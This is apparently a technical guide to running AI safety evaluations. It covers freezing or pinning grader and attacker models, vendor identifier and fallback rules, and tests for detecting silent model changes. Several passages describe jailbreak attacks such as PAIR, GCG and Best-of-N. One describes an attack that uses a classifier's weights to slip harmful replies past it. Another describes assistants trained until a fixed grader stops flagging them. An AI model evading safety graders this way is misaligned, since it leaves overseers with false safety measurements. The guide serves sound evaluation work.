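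Training raised the grader's overall agreement with the blended scores from 0.64 to 0.75 (1 is perfect), and the grader caught 92% of crises. But it caught only 49% of all the failures in the blended scores, and its agreement on advice and personal boundaries fell slightly. These figures cover all 3,000 messages, including ones the grader had trained on, so they probably overstate how well it would grade new conversations. Keeman and Keeman also acknowledge that the blend relies on one psychologist, who helped design the test. The project shows that a small team can build a permanent grader for a specialised task at modest cost, but it gives much weaker evidence that the grader is more accurate than a good hosted one.

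### The case against freezing a grader or attacker

A frozen grader may be less accurate on replies from newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained graders on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy on maths problems fell for every base model and training method they tried. Retraining on the newer answers raised it by up to 7.6 percentage points. These graders chose the correct answer from a pair, which is a different task from recognising harm, but safety graders could easily have the same problem.

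The model family matters as well as the age. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, compared Llama Guard, a classifier built on Meta's Llama models, with human labels. Llama Guard agreed with the labels on 92.6% of replies from Llama 3.1-8B but only 79.2% of those from Qwen3-8B. After correcting for chance agreement, the scores were 0.83 and 0.12. GPT-4.1-mini, a more recent hosted grader, agreed with the human labels even less often on the Qwen replies.

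Developers can also tune a system to a fixed grader, deliberately or not. Suppose an attack makes 10,000 attempts at one request and counts as successful if the grader flags any reply. If every reply is harmless and the grader's false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it will flag about ten of them. Best-of-N is an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts, and it came last in *A Coin Flip for Safety* after the correction for false alarms. A fixed grader can also miss harmful replies when a developer trains an assistant until the grader stops flagging it, because the assistant may have learned to avoid the wording that the grader recognises.

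Publishing a classifier's weights lets other researchers repeat an evaluation, but it also makes the evaluation easier to game. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) describes an attack that uses a classifier's weights to find changes to harmful replies that make the classifier miss them. The classifier had resisted simpler changes, and people confirmed that the altered replies were still harmful.

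A weak attacker model can make the target look misleadingly safe. Chao and colleagues tested several attacks with the same grader. In one attack, PAIR, the open-weight model Mixtral wrote and refined the prompts. PAIR never succeeded against Llama 2 but succeeded on 34% of requests against GPT-4. Another attack, which combined a hand-written template with random search, succeeded on 90% of requests against Llama 2 and 78% against GPT-4. An evaluator who had used only a frozen Mixtral attacker would have reported that Llama 2 resisted every attempt.

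Training against a fixed attack can similarly make a model look more robust than it is. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist GCG, which searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. GCG then succeeded only 5.9% of the time, but the training helped less against attacks that work differently, including PAIR.

### Keeping a frozen model beside a current one

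These objections show that a frozen grader is not enough by itself, but evaluators still need one. They can run it alongside a current grader on the same transcripts, using the frozen grader to compare the target with its earlier versions and the current one to check whether the frozen grader still classifies replies correctly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) pairs HarmBench's classifier with GPT-4.1-mini in this way.

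Suppose the developer in the invented example trains a new version of the assistant, and the frozen grader's rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the current grader's rate falls too, the improvement is probably real. If that rate stays at 15.5%, the new version may have learned to satisfy the frozen grader, or its style may be causing one of the graders to make errors. People should then read the transcripts on which the graders disagree. They should also read some on which the graders agree, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request where its four graders were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

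The evaluator can also retrain the frozen grader from time to time and keep every version. Singh and colleagues found that graders trained on newer answers were about as accurate on older ones as the graders they replaced. If this holds for safety grading, a retrained grader could re-score the stored transcripts and put old and new results on the same scale.

Using separate graders for development and final testing reduces tuning against the final grader. Mazeika and colleagues supply a second classifier for developing attacks and forbid optimising against the main one. The separation is incomplete because the second classifier made 26 of the main one's 41 errors. Chao and colleagues likewise ban submissions that use their grader. Neither team can fully enforce its rule once the weights are public, so a developer with a lot at stake should also keep a private set of human-labelled transcripts.

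An evaluator who prefers a hosted grader can prepare a substitute while the original still works. *JALMBench* (2025), which tests models that accept speech, used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as its main grader and had two open-weight models grade 1,080 of the same items. Agreement among the three was 0.913, where 1 is perfect. If OpenAI retires the snapshot, evaluators will already know how closely the substitutes match it. In their checklist, Chehbouni and colleagues ask whether anyone using a proprietary grader offers an open-source alternative. For ongoing evaluations, they also ask about plans for maintaining or retiring the system.

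### Why the same weights can give different answers

Holding the weights removes the largest source of change, but two runs can still differ slightly. Some of the difference comes from choosing words at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable word every time. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, makes those draws repeatable. Neither setting guarantees that the probabilities stay the same between runs.

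The probabilities can change because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A language model performs billions of such calculations for each word, and several things can change their order or rounding:

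- **Batching:** the software processes several requests together for speed, and the number in the batch can affect the order of the additions.
- **Precision:** storing weights in fewer bits saves memory but rounds them more coarsely.
- **Hardware and software:** different GPUs, or different versions of the same library, may divide up the work differently.

The effect is usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally probable it can change which one ranks first. A grader that only answers yes or no, such as HarmBench's classifier, will change its verdict only on borderline replies. A grader that reasons before giving a verdict has more chances to diverge, because one different word changes the text that all later words build on. Attackers and simulated users diverge further, since the target responds to the changed message.

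Deterministic inference means running the model so that identical requests give identical outputs. The software performs the additions in the same order whatever else is in the batch, which usually makes it slower. This lets an evaluator reproduce stored grades exactly on the same hardware with the same software. It does not guarantee the same output on a different GPU, and a reproducible verdict can still be wrong. Keeman and Keeman write that anyone can re-run their grader with a fixed seed and get the same score. This is safe to expect on one unchanged machine, but less safe between a Mac and a Linux computer.

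Evaluators should test a model separately after any large change in its precision. When Keeman and Keeman compressed their grader to roughly four bits per weight, about 16% of its outputs broke off early. With the eight-bit version, 99.7% of outputs were complete. Evaluators should also record and store the exact compressed file, because a model's name alone does not identify which version was used.

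### Choosing by role and by how long the evidence must last

| Role | For a decision in the next few months | For comparisons over several years |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Whichever model agrees best with people on a sample of the target's own replies | A frozen grader on the evaluator's machines, a current grader beside it, and new human labels for each major version of the target |
| Attacker | The strongest attackers available, including people | A frozen open-weight attacker for comparison, plus the strongest current attackers for estimating risk |
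| Simulated user | The model whose conversations people find most realistic | An open-weight model that passes the same check, with ordinary code controlling as much of its behaviour as possible |
| Filter, translator or embedding model | Any model that works well on a checked sample | A small open-weight model on the evaluator's machines |

The developer in the invented example needs both hosted models and models it runs itself. The 12% ceiling is a claim about how dangerous the assistant is now, so it calls for the strongest attacker and the most accurate grader available, even if both are hosted. Comparing the assistant with its next version calls for an attacker and a grader that will still be available when that version is tested. These are easiest to add during the first evaluation, when the developer can run them alongside the hosted models and measure how far their results differ.

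## What a pinned model identifier fixes and what it leaves open

Pinning is the main protection against change for an evaluator who keeps using a hosted model. How much it protects depends on what the vendor promises about the identifier, which varies between vendors.

### What vendors promise about their model names

Evaluators can buy access to a model from the company that made it or from a cloud platform that resells it, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock. Each seller can use a different name for the same model and make different promises about it.

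| Kind of name | Example | What the vendor promises | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic identifier, 4.6 generation and later | claude-sonnet-4-6 | The same weights and configuration | Until retirement |
| Anthropic dated identifier, earlier models | claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 | The same weights and configuration | Until retirement |
| Anthropic short alias, earlier models | claude-haiku-4-5 | The latest dated snapshot of that version | Until a newer snapshot appears |
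| OpenAI snapshot | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Consistent performance and behaviour | No stated period |
| OpenAI "latest" name | chat-latest | The latest model in ChatGPT | Until the next update |
| Google stable model | gemini-3.5-flash | A model that "usually" doesn't change | No stated period |
| Google preview | gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025 | Two weeks' notice of deprecation | No stated period |
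| Google "latest" name | gemini-flash-latest | The newest release of that type | Until the next release |
| Azure, generally available version | gpt-5.1, version 2025-11-13 | The same weights and API | Usually 18 months from launch |
| Azure preview | Any version labelled "Preview" | Nothing about weights | Until Microsoft upgrades or retires it |
| Bedrock identifier | global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2 | No automatic move to another model | Until the end-of-life date |

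Anthropic makes the firmest promise, which is that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier and gives any updated version a new one. An evaluator who finds an old alias in a configuration file can use the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model* to look up the full identifier and release date.

Readers who mistake Anthropic's dateless names for aliases may wrongly conclude that a published study used an unpinned model. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) compares four graders, including Claude Opus 4.7 and gpt-4o-mini, and gives no date for either in the comparison. The name Claude Opus 4.7 is enough to identify the weights, because only one snapshot of that model exists under Anthropic's rule. The name gpt-4o-mini is less informative, because that model also has a dated version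 (2024-07-18) and the short name doesn't show whether the researchers requested it.

OpenAI's names are harder to interpret. For several older models, the short name is an alias for a dated snapshot. A user's list in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, matches gpt-5 to the 7 August 2025 release and gpt-5.2 to the 11 December 2025 release. GPT-6 Astra has no dated name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only gpt-6-astra under snapshots and aliases, and gives the same name as the "default snapshot". An evaluator can reasonably treat it as a snapshot, and has nothing more specific to request. But the page lacks Anthropic's explicit promise that an undated name will never be reassigned to a different snapshot, and some of OpenAI's undated names are aliases, such as gpt-5.6, which OpenAI routes to gpt-5.6-sol.

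The model behind a name that ends in "latest" changes over time. OpenAI updated chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, so an evaluation that ran from the start of June to the end of October could have used four different models. OpenAI's catalogue, *Models*, lists its moderation model as omni-moderation-latest, so an evaluator who screens prompts with it may be using an alias without having chosen one. OpenAI also has aliases for approved cybersecurity users. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the model behind such an alias can change and depends on the user's approved access, so two organisations that send the same name may reach different models.

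Google recommends a specific stable model for most finished applications. It emails users two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" name. Google switched gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, according to the copy of its changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

On Google's cloud platform, a short model name is sometimes the most specific one available. In a table from May 2026, Google lists gemini-2.0-flash as an automatically updated alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001, so an evaluator could pin the longer name. The same table lists gemini-2.5-pro as an alias for itself, so there is no more specific name to pin.

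### How Google redirected a dated Gemini model

A date in a model's name does not guarantee that the model stays fixed. In spring 2025, developers could request a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the date 03-25 in its name. On 6 May, Google released a newer preview, 05-06. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) wrote that 03-25 "now points to the most recent version (05-06)" and that developers needed to do nothing to use the improved model.

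Requests for the March model returned the May model's answers. This was convenient for many applications, because the new version wrote better code, made fewer errors when calling outside tools, and cost the same. But an evaluator who had pinned 03-25 as a grader and scored half of a set of transcripts on 5 May and the rest on 7 May would have used two graders. A results file with only the requested name would show one, so the evaluator would need the time of each request to separate the two halves.

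The announcement described the redirect as already in effect, so an evaluator who learned of it there could not run both models side by side. Google's current rules don't clearly prevent this from happening again, because Google promises two weeks' notice before it deprecates a preview but doesn't promise to keep the same weights behind the preview's name until then. A preview is therefore a poor choice for a grader that has to produce comparable results over months, even if its name includes a date.

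### Automatic upgrades on Azure and other clouds

On Azure, an evaluator's code requests a deployment, a named slot that the evaluator creates and assigns to a model version. An automatic upgrade changes the version but keeps the deployment. Code that calls a deployment named "safety-grader" will therefore keep working after an upgrade, but its grades will come from a different model version.

Microsoft's *Working with models* describes three upgrade policies for standard deployments:

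- **OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable** upgrades the deployment within two weeks after Microsoft names a new default version.
- **OnceCurrentVersionExpired** keeps the chosen version until its retirement date, then upgrades to the current default.
- **NoAutoUpgrade** never upgrades, and the deployment stops working at retirement.

If the evaluator leaves the upgrade policy unset, Azure applies OnceCurrentVersionExpired, so choosing a specific version is not enough to prevent a substitution. NoAutoUpgrade is the right choice for safety evaluations because it makes requests fail once the version is retired, and a failed request is easier to notice than a grade from the wrong model, which looks like any other grade.

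Such an upgrade happened in March 2026, when Microsoft retired two versions of gpt-4o and moved standard deployments to gpt-5.1. *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API* (Mamidgi, 2026) reproduces the customer notice in full. The notice set gpt-5.1 as the replacement on 9 March, and deployments with automatic upgrades would switch in the weeks before retirement on 31 March. Microsoft schedules these upgrades by region, so two teams running the same evaluation in different regions could have had different graders on the same day.

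A moderator told Mamidgi that Azure would not upgrade these deployments by default. This conflicts with Microsoft's documentation on unset policies, so the evaluator should read the policy from the deployment itself. According to Microsoft, querying the deployment also returns its current model version.

The policies do not let customers keep a preview version. When Microsoft retires one, it either moves every deployment to a replacement or ends the service. Deployments with reserved capacity, which Microsoft calls "provisioned", are safer in this respect because Azure never upgrades them automatically.

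According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched since 7 September 2026, requests to a Bedrock model fail once it reaches its end of life, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider. Databricks instead redirected calls from one Gemini model to another in November. An evaluator who uses a reseller therefore has to check the reseller's rules as well as the original vendor's.

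### What can change around fixed weights

Anthropic can change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model even when its weights stay fixed. If a model's behavior changes under a previously stable identifier, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. Changes to each of these components could affect a grader of harmful text differently.

The router could begin sending requests to machines with different hardware or numerical precision, which could flip some borderline verdicts.

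A change in sampling logic could do the same, and would affect a model playing an attacker or a simulated user more than one acting as a grader. Evaluators often set a low temperature to reduce randomness, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom values for temperature or for top_p, a setting that limits the choice to the most probable words. It also doesn't return log probabilities, which some tests for hidden changes need.

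A change in the safety classifiers may be the most serious of the three, because a grader's input is full of the material that classifiers are built to detect. Suppose the assistant stays the same, but a stricter classifier blocks 16 of the 40 transcripts that the grader flagged in the invented example. If the software leaves these out, the observed rate falls from 10% to 6.3% (24 out of 384). If it counts them as harmless, the rate falls to 6%.

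The same fault could hide a real deterioration. Suppose the next version of the assistant is worse, and the grader would flag 60 of its 400 conversations, or 15%. If the classifier blocks the same share of those 60 (24), the developer sees 36 flags in 376 conversations, or 9.6%, which is below the 12% ceiling.

Changes to other parts of the serving stack can also affect results. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, it fixed a bug in how the API encoded images for them, but kept the same model names. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images, and OpenAI recommended that users with image inputs rerun their evaluations. A grader that judged screenshots from a computer-using agent could have given different verdicts before and after the fix.

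Results can also depend on what other requests the evaluator has sent. OpenAI runs additional safety checks on some requests about cybersecurity or biology. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily check all of its requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, whatever the subject. These checks can delay or block a response. A team that tests for biological misuse and then grades customer-service transcripts may therefore lose some grades that another team would receive. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also monitors some agent work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review, which could interrupt an attacker model that is playing a deceptive character.

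Microsoft promises that security patches to the software running a generally available model do not affect the model's outputs, but the promise does not mention content filters or routing.

### When a different model answers

A pinned request can also be answered by a different model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safety classifiers that can decline a request, and a less capable model can then answer instead. On Anthropic's API, this fallback happens only if the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Several later models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, have similar classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 does not, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

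With fallback turned off, a declined request still returns HTTP status 200, the standard code for a successful web request. The stop_reason field is set to "refusal", and the text may be empty. Software that checks only for errors will treat the empty text as the grader's answer.

With fallback turned on, an evaluator can name up to three substitutes or let Anthropic choose. At first Anthropic allowed only Claude Opus 4.8 as a substitute for Fable 5, but its *Fallback credit* now also lists Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who lets Anthropic choose has pinned only the main model, because the substitute depends on the type of refusal and can change as the company revises its recommendations.

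The response does reveal the substitution. Its model field names the model that produced the answer, a marker in the content shows where one model took over from another, and a list called usage.iterations records each attempt. But an evaluator can miss it in two situations:

- **Streaming:** when the API sends a reply piece by piece, the classifier may intervene partway through. The substitute then continues from the partial text, so the reply contains the work of two models. The opening event has already named the requested model, and the substitute's name comes later.
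- **Later turns:** after a substitution, the API sends the rest of that conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those turns have no marker, because no model declined them. The model field and usage.iterations still identify the substitute.

The second situation matters most for attackers and simulated users. For example, an attacker could run on Fable 5 for the first three messages of a conversation and on Opus 4.8 for the next twenty, so the target would face a weaker opponent than the evaluator intended.

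If the hosted model is a grader, the fallback model would probably score the transcripts with the most dangerous content. The harm rate would then combine two graders with different error rates, and the classifier would determine which transcripts each one scored. It's better to turn fallback off, count the refusals, and have people or one named second grader score the refused transcripts. The evaluator can report the number of refusals and the harm rate with and without the refused transcripts.

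Anthropic's classifiers also decline requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, regardless of what the transcript contains. A common trigger is a "reasoning" field in the requested output, which many grading templates include because evaluators want to see why a grader reached its verdict. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead. The evaluator should treat the reworded template as a new version of the grader, since changes in wording can alter verdicts.

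OpenAI's API documentation describes no equivalent substitution. If OpenAI's systems detect suspicious cybersecurity activity, requests to the affected models may return an error with the code cyber_policy. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user whose request needs extra checks may have the option to retry it with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI states that this control will not switch models silently.

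Evaluation software can record some of this automatically. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect logs both the requested and the substitute model and counts the substitutions in each test item. By default, an item usually scores zero if the target model refuses it, and the score alone does not distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt. In a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a blocked model would therefore look incapable. The fail_on_refusal option turns such refusals into visible errors, and evaluators can set it separately for the grader.

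### A pinning procedure

An evaluator can pin each hosted model with the following steps, and should store the results with the transcripts:

1. **Request the most specific identifier.** Look up any alias and replace it with the snapshot behind it. Avoid previews and names that end in "latest". On Azure, record the model version as well as the deployment name, and set the policy to NoAutoUpgrade.
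2. **Fix the platform, endpoint and region.** On Bedrock, the prefix of a Claude identifier, such as "global." or "us.", is part of this choice. Inspect's fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API, so moving the same evaluation to another platform can change what happens after a refusal. Record the API version, any beta features, and the deployment type or speed tier. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI began treating requests marked "priority" as requests for its new Fast mode, so the same setting can come to mean something else.
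3. **Set every option explicitly, including those left at their defaults.** These include the reasoning level, the maximum length of the reply and, where the model allows it, the temperature. GPT-6 Astra has five reasoning levels, from low to max. Defaults can change: in October 2026, OpenAI altered how its Agents API compacts long conversations unless the user specifies otherwise.
4. **Store the exact text that surrounds the transcript.** This means the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the grading template, and the descriptions of any tools. A copy in version control, which tracks every edit, prevents small corrections from going unrecorded.
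5. **Decide what happens after a refusal.** Turn fallback off, or name one substitute and its settings.
6. **Check the configuration before and after each run.** On Azure, query the deployment for its version and upgrade policy. For any vendor, save the relevant changelog entries, since the online version may change.

During the run, the evaluator should save the complete raw response to every call. Saving only the fields that seem useful is risky because evaluation software may not preserve everything. Anthropic's fallback marker, for example, has a place for the category of the original refusal, but UK AISI states that the API doesn't report it. The raw response would settle the matter for any particular call. These are the most important details to keep:

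| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Time of the request, and the request or response ID | Whether the call came before or after a known change; the vendor can also use a request ID to investigate |
| Requested model and returned model | A substitution or an alias |
| Full reply and stop reason | An empty, blocked or incomplete verdict |
| Refusal category, if any | Which kind of classifier intervened |
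| Fallback markers and the record of each attempt | Which model wrote each part of the reply |
| Input and output token counts (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes) | An unexpected change in what the model received or how much it wrote |
| Error codes and retries | Blocked requests that would otherwise disappear from the results |

If the model identifier in the response differs from the one requested, the software should stop the run or set the item aside until someone has checked it. A matching identifier is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the provider can change a classifier or sampler without changing the identifier. To detect that kind of change, the evaluator has to send the same test requests repeatedly and compare the replies.

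## Checking whether a pinned model has changed

Researchers have built several statistical tests for detecting when a hosted model has changed but its name has not. Each one checks whether the model's replies at different times differ by more than chance would explain. The tests differ in how many requests they need, what the vendor's API has to return, and how small a change they can detect.

### Two cases of changed behaviour

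Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March snapshot to 51.1% in the June one. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but average response length fell from 638 characters to about four. The June snapshot usually answered just "No" and classified nearly every number as composite. Over the same three months, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

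Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay about the paper's first version, argues that the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not. That version tested only prime numbers, so the essay's writers added 500 composite numbers. They found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always "composite". In most cases neither snapshot did the arithmetic, so the score fell because the model's usual guess had changed.

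The 84.0% comes from a revised version of the paper that used equal numbers of primes and composites, and it seems to contradict the essay. A likely explanation is that the essay's composites were harder. It used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou says it is very difficult to tell whether either model is getting better or worse in general.

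The distinction between behaviour and ability matters less for a grader. If a grader used to reason before each verdict and now answers in one word, a new prompt might restore the reasoning, but verdicts under the old prompt are no longer comparable with earlier ones. The study is also limited as evidence of drift because it compared two named snapshots, and an evaluator who had pinned the March snapshot would have kept it for as long as OpenAI offered it.

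Pinning would not have helped with the faults that affected Claude in August and early September 2025. In its postmortem, Anthropic attributed them to three infrastructure problems, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. The symptoms varied with the model and platform, which made the causes hard to find. Anthropic was running Claude on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

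An intermittent fault is hard to see in an evaluation's results. If the developer in the invented example had graded all 400 conversations at that peak, the fault would have affected about 64 of them. The grader would normally flag only about six of those. Even if it missed all six, the observed flag rate would fall from 10% to 8.5%, which looks like ordinary sampling variation.

### Comparing samples of text

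Asking a model to identify itself rarely works as a check on its identity. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this with several open-weight models, and the answers gave only the model family and the developer. Direct questions about size or numerical precision produced reliable answers less than 5% of the time.

Model equality testing compares samples of ordinary replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed it mainly to check whether companies that host open-weight models serve the original weights. It can also compare an API with the same API at an earlier date, in six steps:

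1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. On the day of pinning, collect about ten replies to each prompt, up to a fixed length, and store them.
3. On the day of the check, collect the same number of replies with the same settings.
4. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same character. For example, "unsafe" and "unsure" match at four positions out of six.
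5. Calculate the distance between the two samples: the average match between two old replies, plus the average match between two new replies, minus twice the average match between an old reply and a new one.
6. Mix the old and new replies together, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this about 1,000 times.

Suppose two old replies match at 12 positions on average, two new replies also match at 12, and an old reply and a new one match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, an old reply and a new one would match about as often as two old ones, and the distance would be close to zero.

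The sixth step is a permutation test, which shows how large a distance chance alone can produce. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the evaluator can conclude that the replies have changed. The evaluator doesn't need an answer key or any assumptions about what the change might look like, but has to collect the first sample before anything changes.

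Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a real change. They altered five open-weight models, either by storing the weights at lower precision or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. With 250 replies from each version, median power was 77.4%. The test detected nearly every swap of one model for another. The exceptions were swaps within the Llama family, such as Llama 3 8B for Llama 3.1 8B, where power was around 75%.

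Other text-based tests measure similarity differently. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, compare features such as sentiment and the variety of words. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, which sends 800 very short requests and converts the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. In trials on a model they hosted themselves, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower precision at the next check. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, detection took 18 checks.

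*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API reply per prompt. The test ranks that reply among many from a trusted copy of the model, which the auditor runs on their own machines, so it works only for open-weight models.

### Tracking log-probabilities

The output text shows only the token the model chose at each step, and a small change in the probabilities often doesn't change that choice. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and lower probabilities have more negative log-probabilities.

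Log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding effects from batching and hardware, so an evaluator cannot just check whether today's values equal yesterday's. Chauvin and colleagues compare averages instead. They send the single letter "x" as a prompt, ask for one token of output, and save the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens. They repeat the request several times at each date. If a token is missing from one of the lists, they give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

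For each token i, let aᵢ be its average log-probability in the earlier sample and bᵢ its average in the later one. With n tokens in total, the test statistic is the average absolute difference:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose there are only two tokens. The average for "Yes" moves from −0.2 to −0.5, and the average for "No" moves from −1.8 to −1.2. The differences are 0.3 and 0.6, so their mean, S, is 0.45. To check whether 0.45 is unusually large, the evaluator runs a permutation test: they pool the saved lists, split them at random many times, and count how often a split gives an S of at least 0.45.

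A prompt of one arbitrary letter, such as "x", is enough to check for a change because most changes to a model alter its output probabilities on every prompt. Retraining, for example, usually adjusts all the weights. Chauvin and colleagues tried prompts of up to 33 tokens and found them only about one percentage point more accurate than "x" at detecting changes.

### Watching prompts on which two tokens tie

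The same research group developed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) for the many APIs that don't return log-probabilities. It needs only the first token of each reply and relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most probable.

On most prompts one token has a clear lead, so at temperature zero a slightly altered model still gives the same answer. On a border input the top tokens are tied, and rounding differences decide between them, so the answer varies across repeated requests. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, after which every request returns the same token. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, border inputs become ever more sensitive to small changes, while all other prompts become useless for detecting them. Limited numerical precision makes exact ties fairly common in practice, although in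 theory they should almost never occur.

To set up the test, the evaluator sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer, which are called border inputs. The evaluator then sends each border input 50 times and records which tokens appear. To check for a change later, the evaluator sends the same prompts a few more times. In the simplest version of the test, the evaluator reports a change if a token appears in one set of responses but not the other.

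This rule can raise a false alarm when the model has not changed, because a small set of draws may miss one of the tied tokens by chance. For k equally likely tokens, n reference draws and m check draws, the probability of a false alarm is at most:

k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ + k(1 − 1/k)ᵐ

With two tied tokens and 50 reference draws, the first term is 2 × (1/2)⁵⁰, which is practically zero. The second term depends on the size of the check:

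- With 3 draws, it is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.
- With 10 draws, it is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002.

The calculation is the same as for tossing a fair coin. Three tosses all land on the same side a quarter of the time, while ten do so about once in 500 attempts.

With a false-alarm probability of 0.002 per check, a single border input checked every hour with ten draws would produce about 17 false alarms a year. Twenty draws would reduce this to about one in 60 years. The bound assumes that the tied tokens are equally likely. If one of them appears 90% of the time, ten draws will miss the other about 35% of the time. An evaluator should therefore look at the split among the 50 reference draws before relying on these figures.

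Chauvin and colleagues use five border inputs and draw only three samples from each per check. For each input, they measure how far the token shares have moved from the reference shares, then average the five distances. If the reference split was even and a check returns only one of the two tokens, the distance for that input is 0.5. Chance can easily produce this on one input, but seldom on all five, and even more seldom for several days in a row.

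### Accuracy and cost

The two studies by Chauvin and colleagues tested these methods on TinyChange, a benchmark of open-weight models with small, controlled changes. Some of the changed models had received only one extra training step. The studies report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

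| Test | What the evaluator needs | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing, original settings | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Model equality testing at temperature zero | Text and control over temperature | 0.88 | $67 |
| B3IT | Text, control over temperature, and a visible first token | 0.90 | $2.20 |
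| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The figures for B3IT and for model equality testing at temperature zero come from the later study, which used nine models, and the rest come from the earlier one, which used five. Small differences in AUC between the two sets of figures therefore mean little. The differences in cost are much larger and come mostly from the number of tokens used. Log-probability tracking used 28 input and 20 output tokens per test, while model equality testing used about 29,000 input and 20,000 output tokens.

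Model equality testing scores worse on TinyChange than its 77.4% power might suggest because many of the changes there are much smaller than the ones Gao and colleagues tried. An evaluator may not need to detect a change as small as a single training step, which might never alter a grade. Cost also matters less to someone monitoring two or three models than to someone monitoring hundreds. A daily check with model equality testing would cost about $6 a year at the same prices, though more for an expensive model or one that reasons at length before answering.

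### What the tests have found on commercial APIs

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) from ten providers, once an hour, for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule makes false alarms less likely, but small changes go unreported.

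There were 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable.

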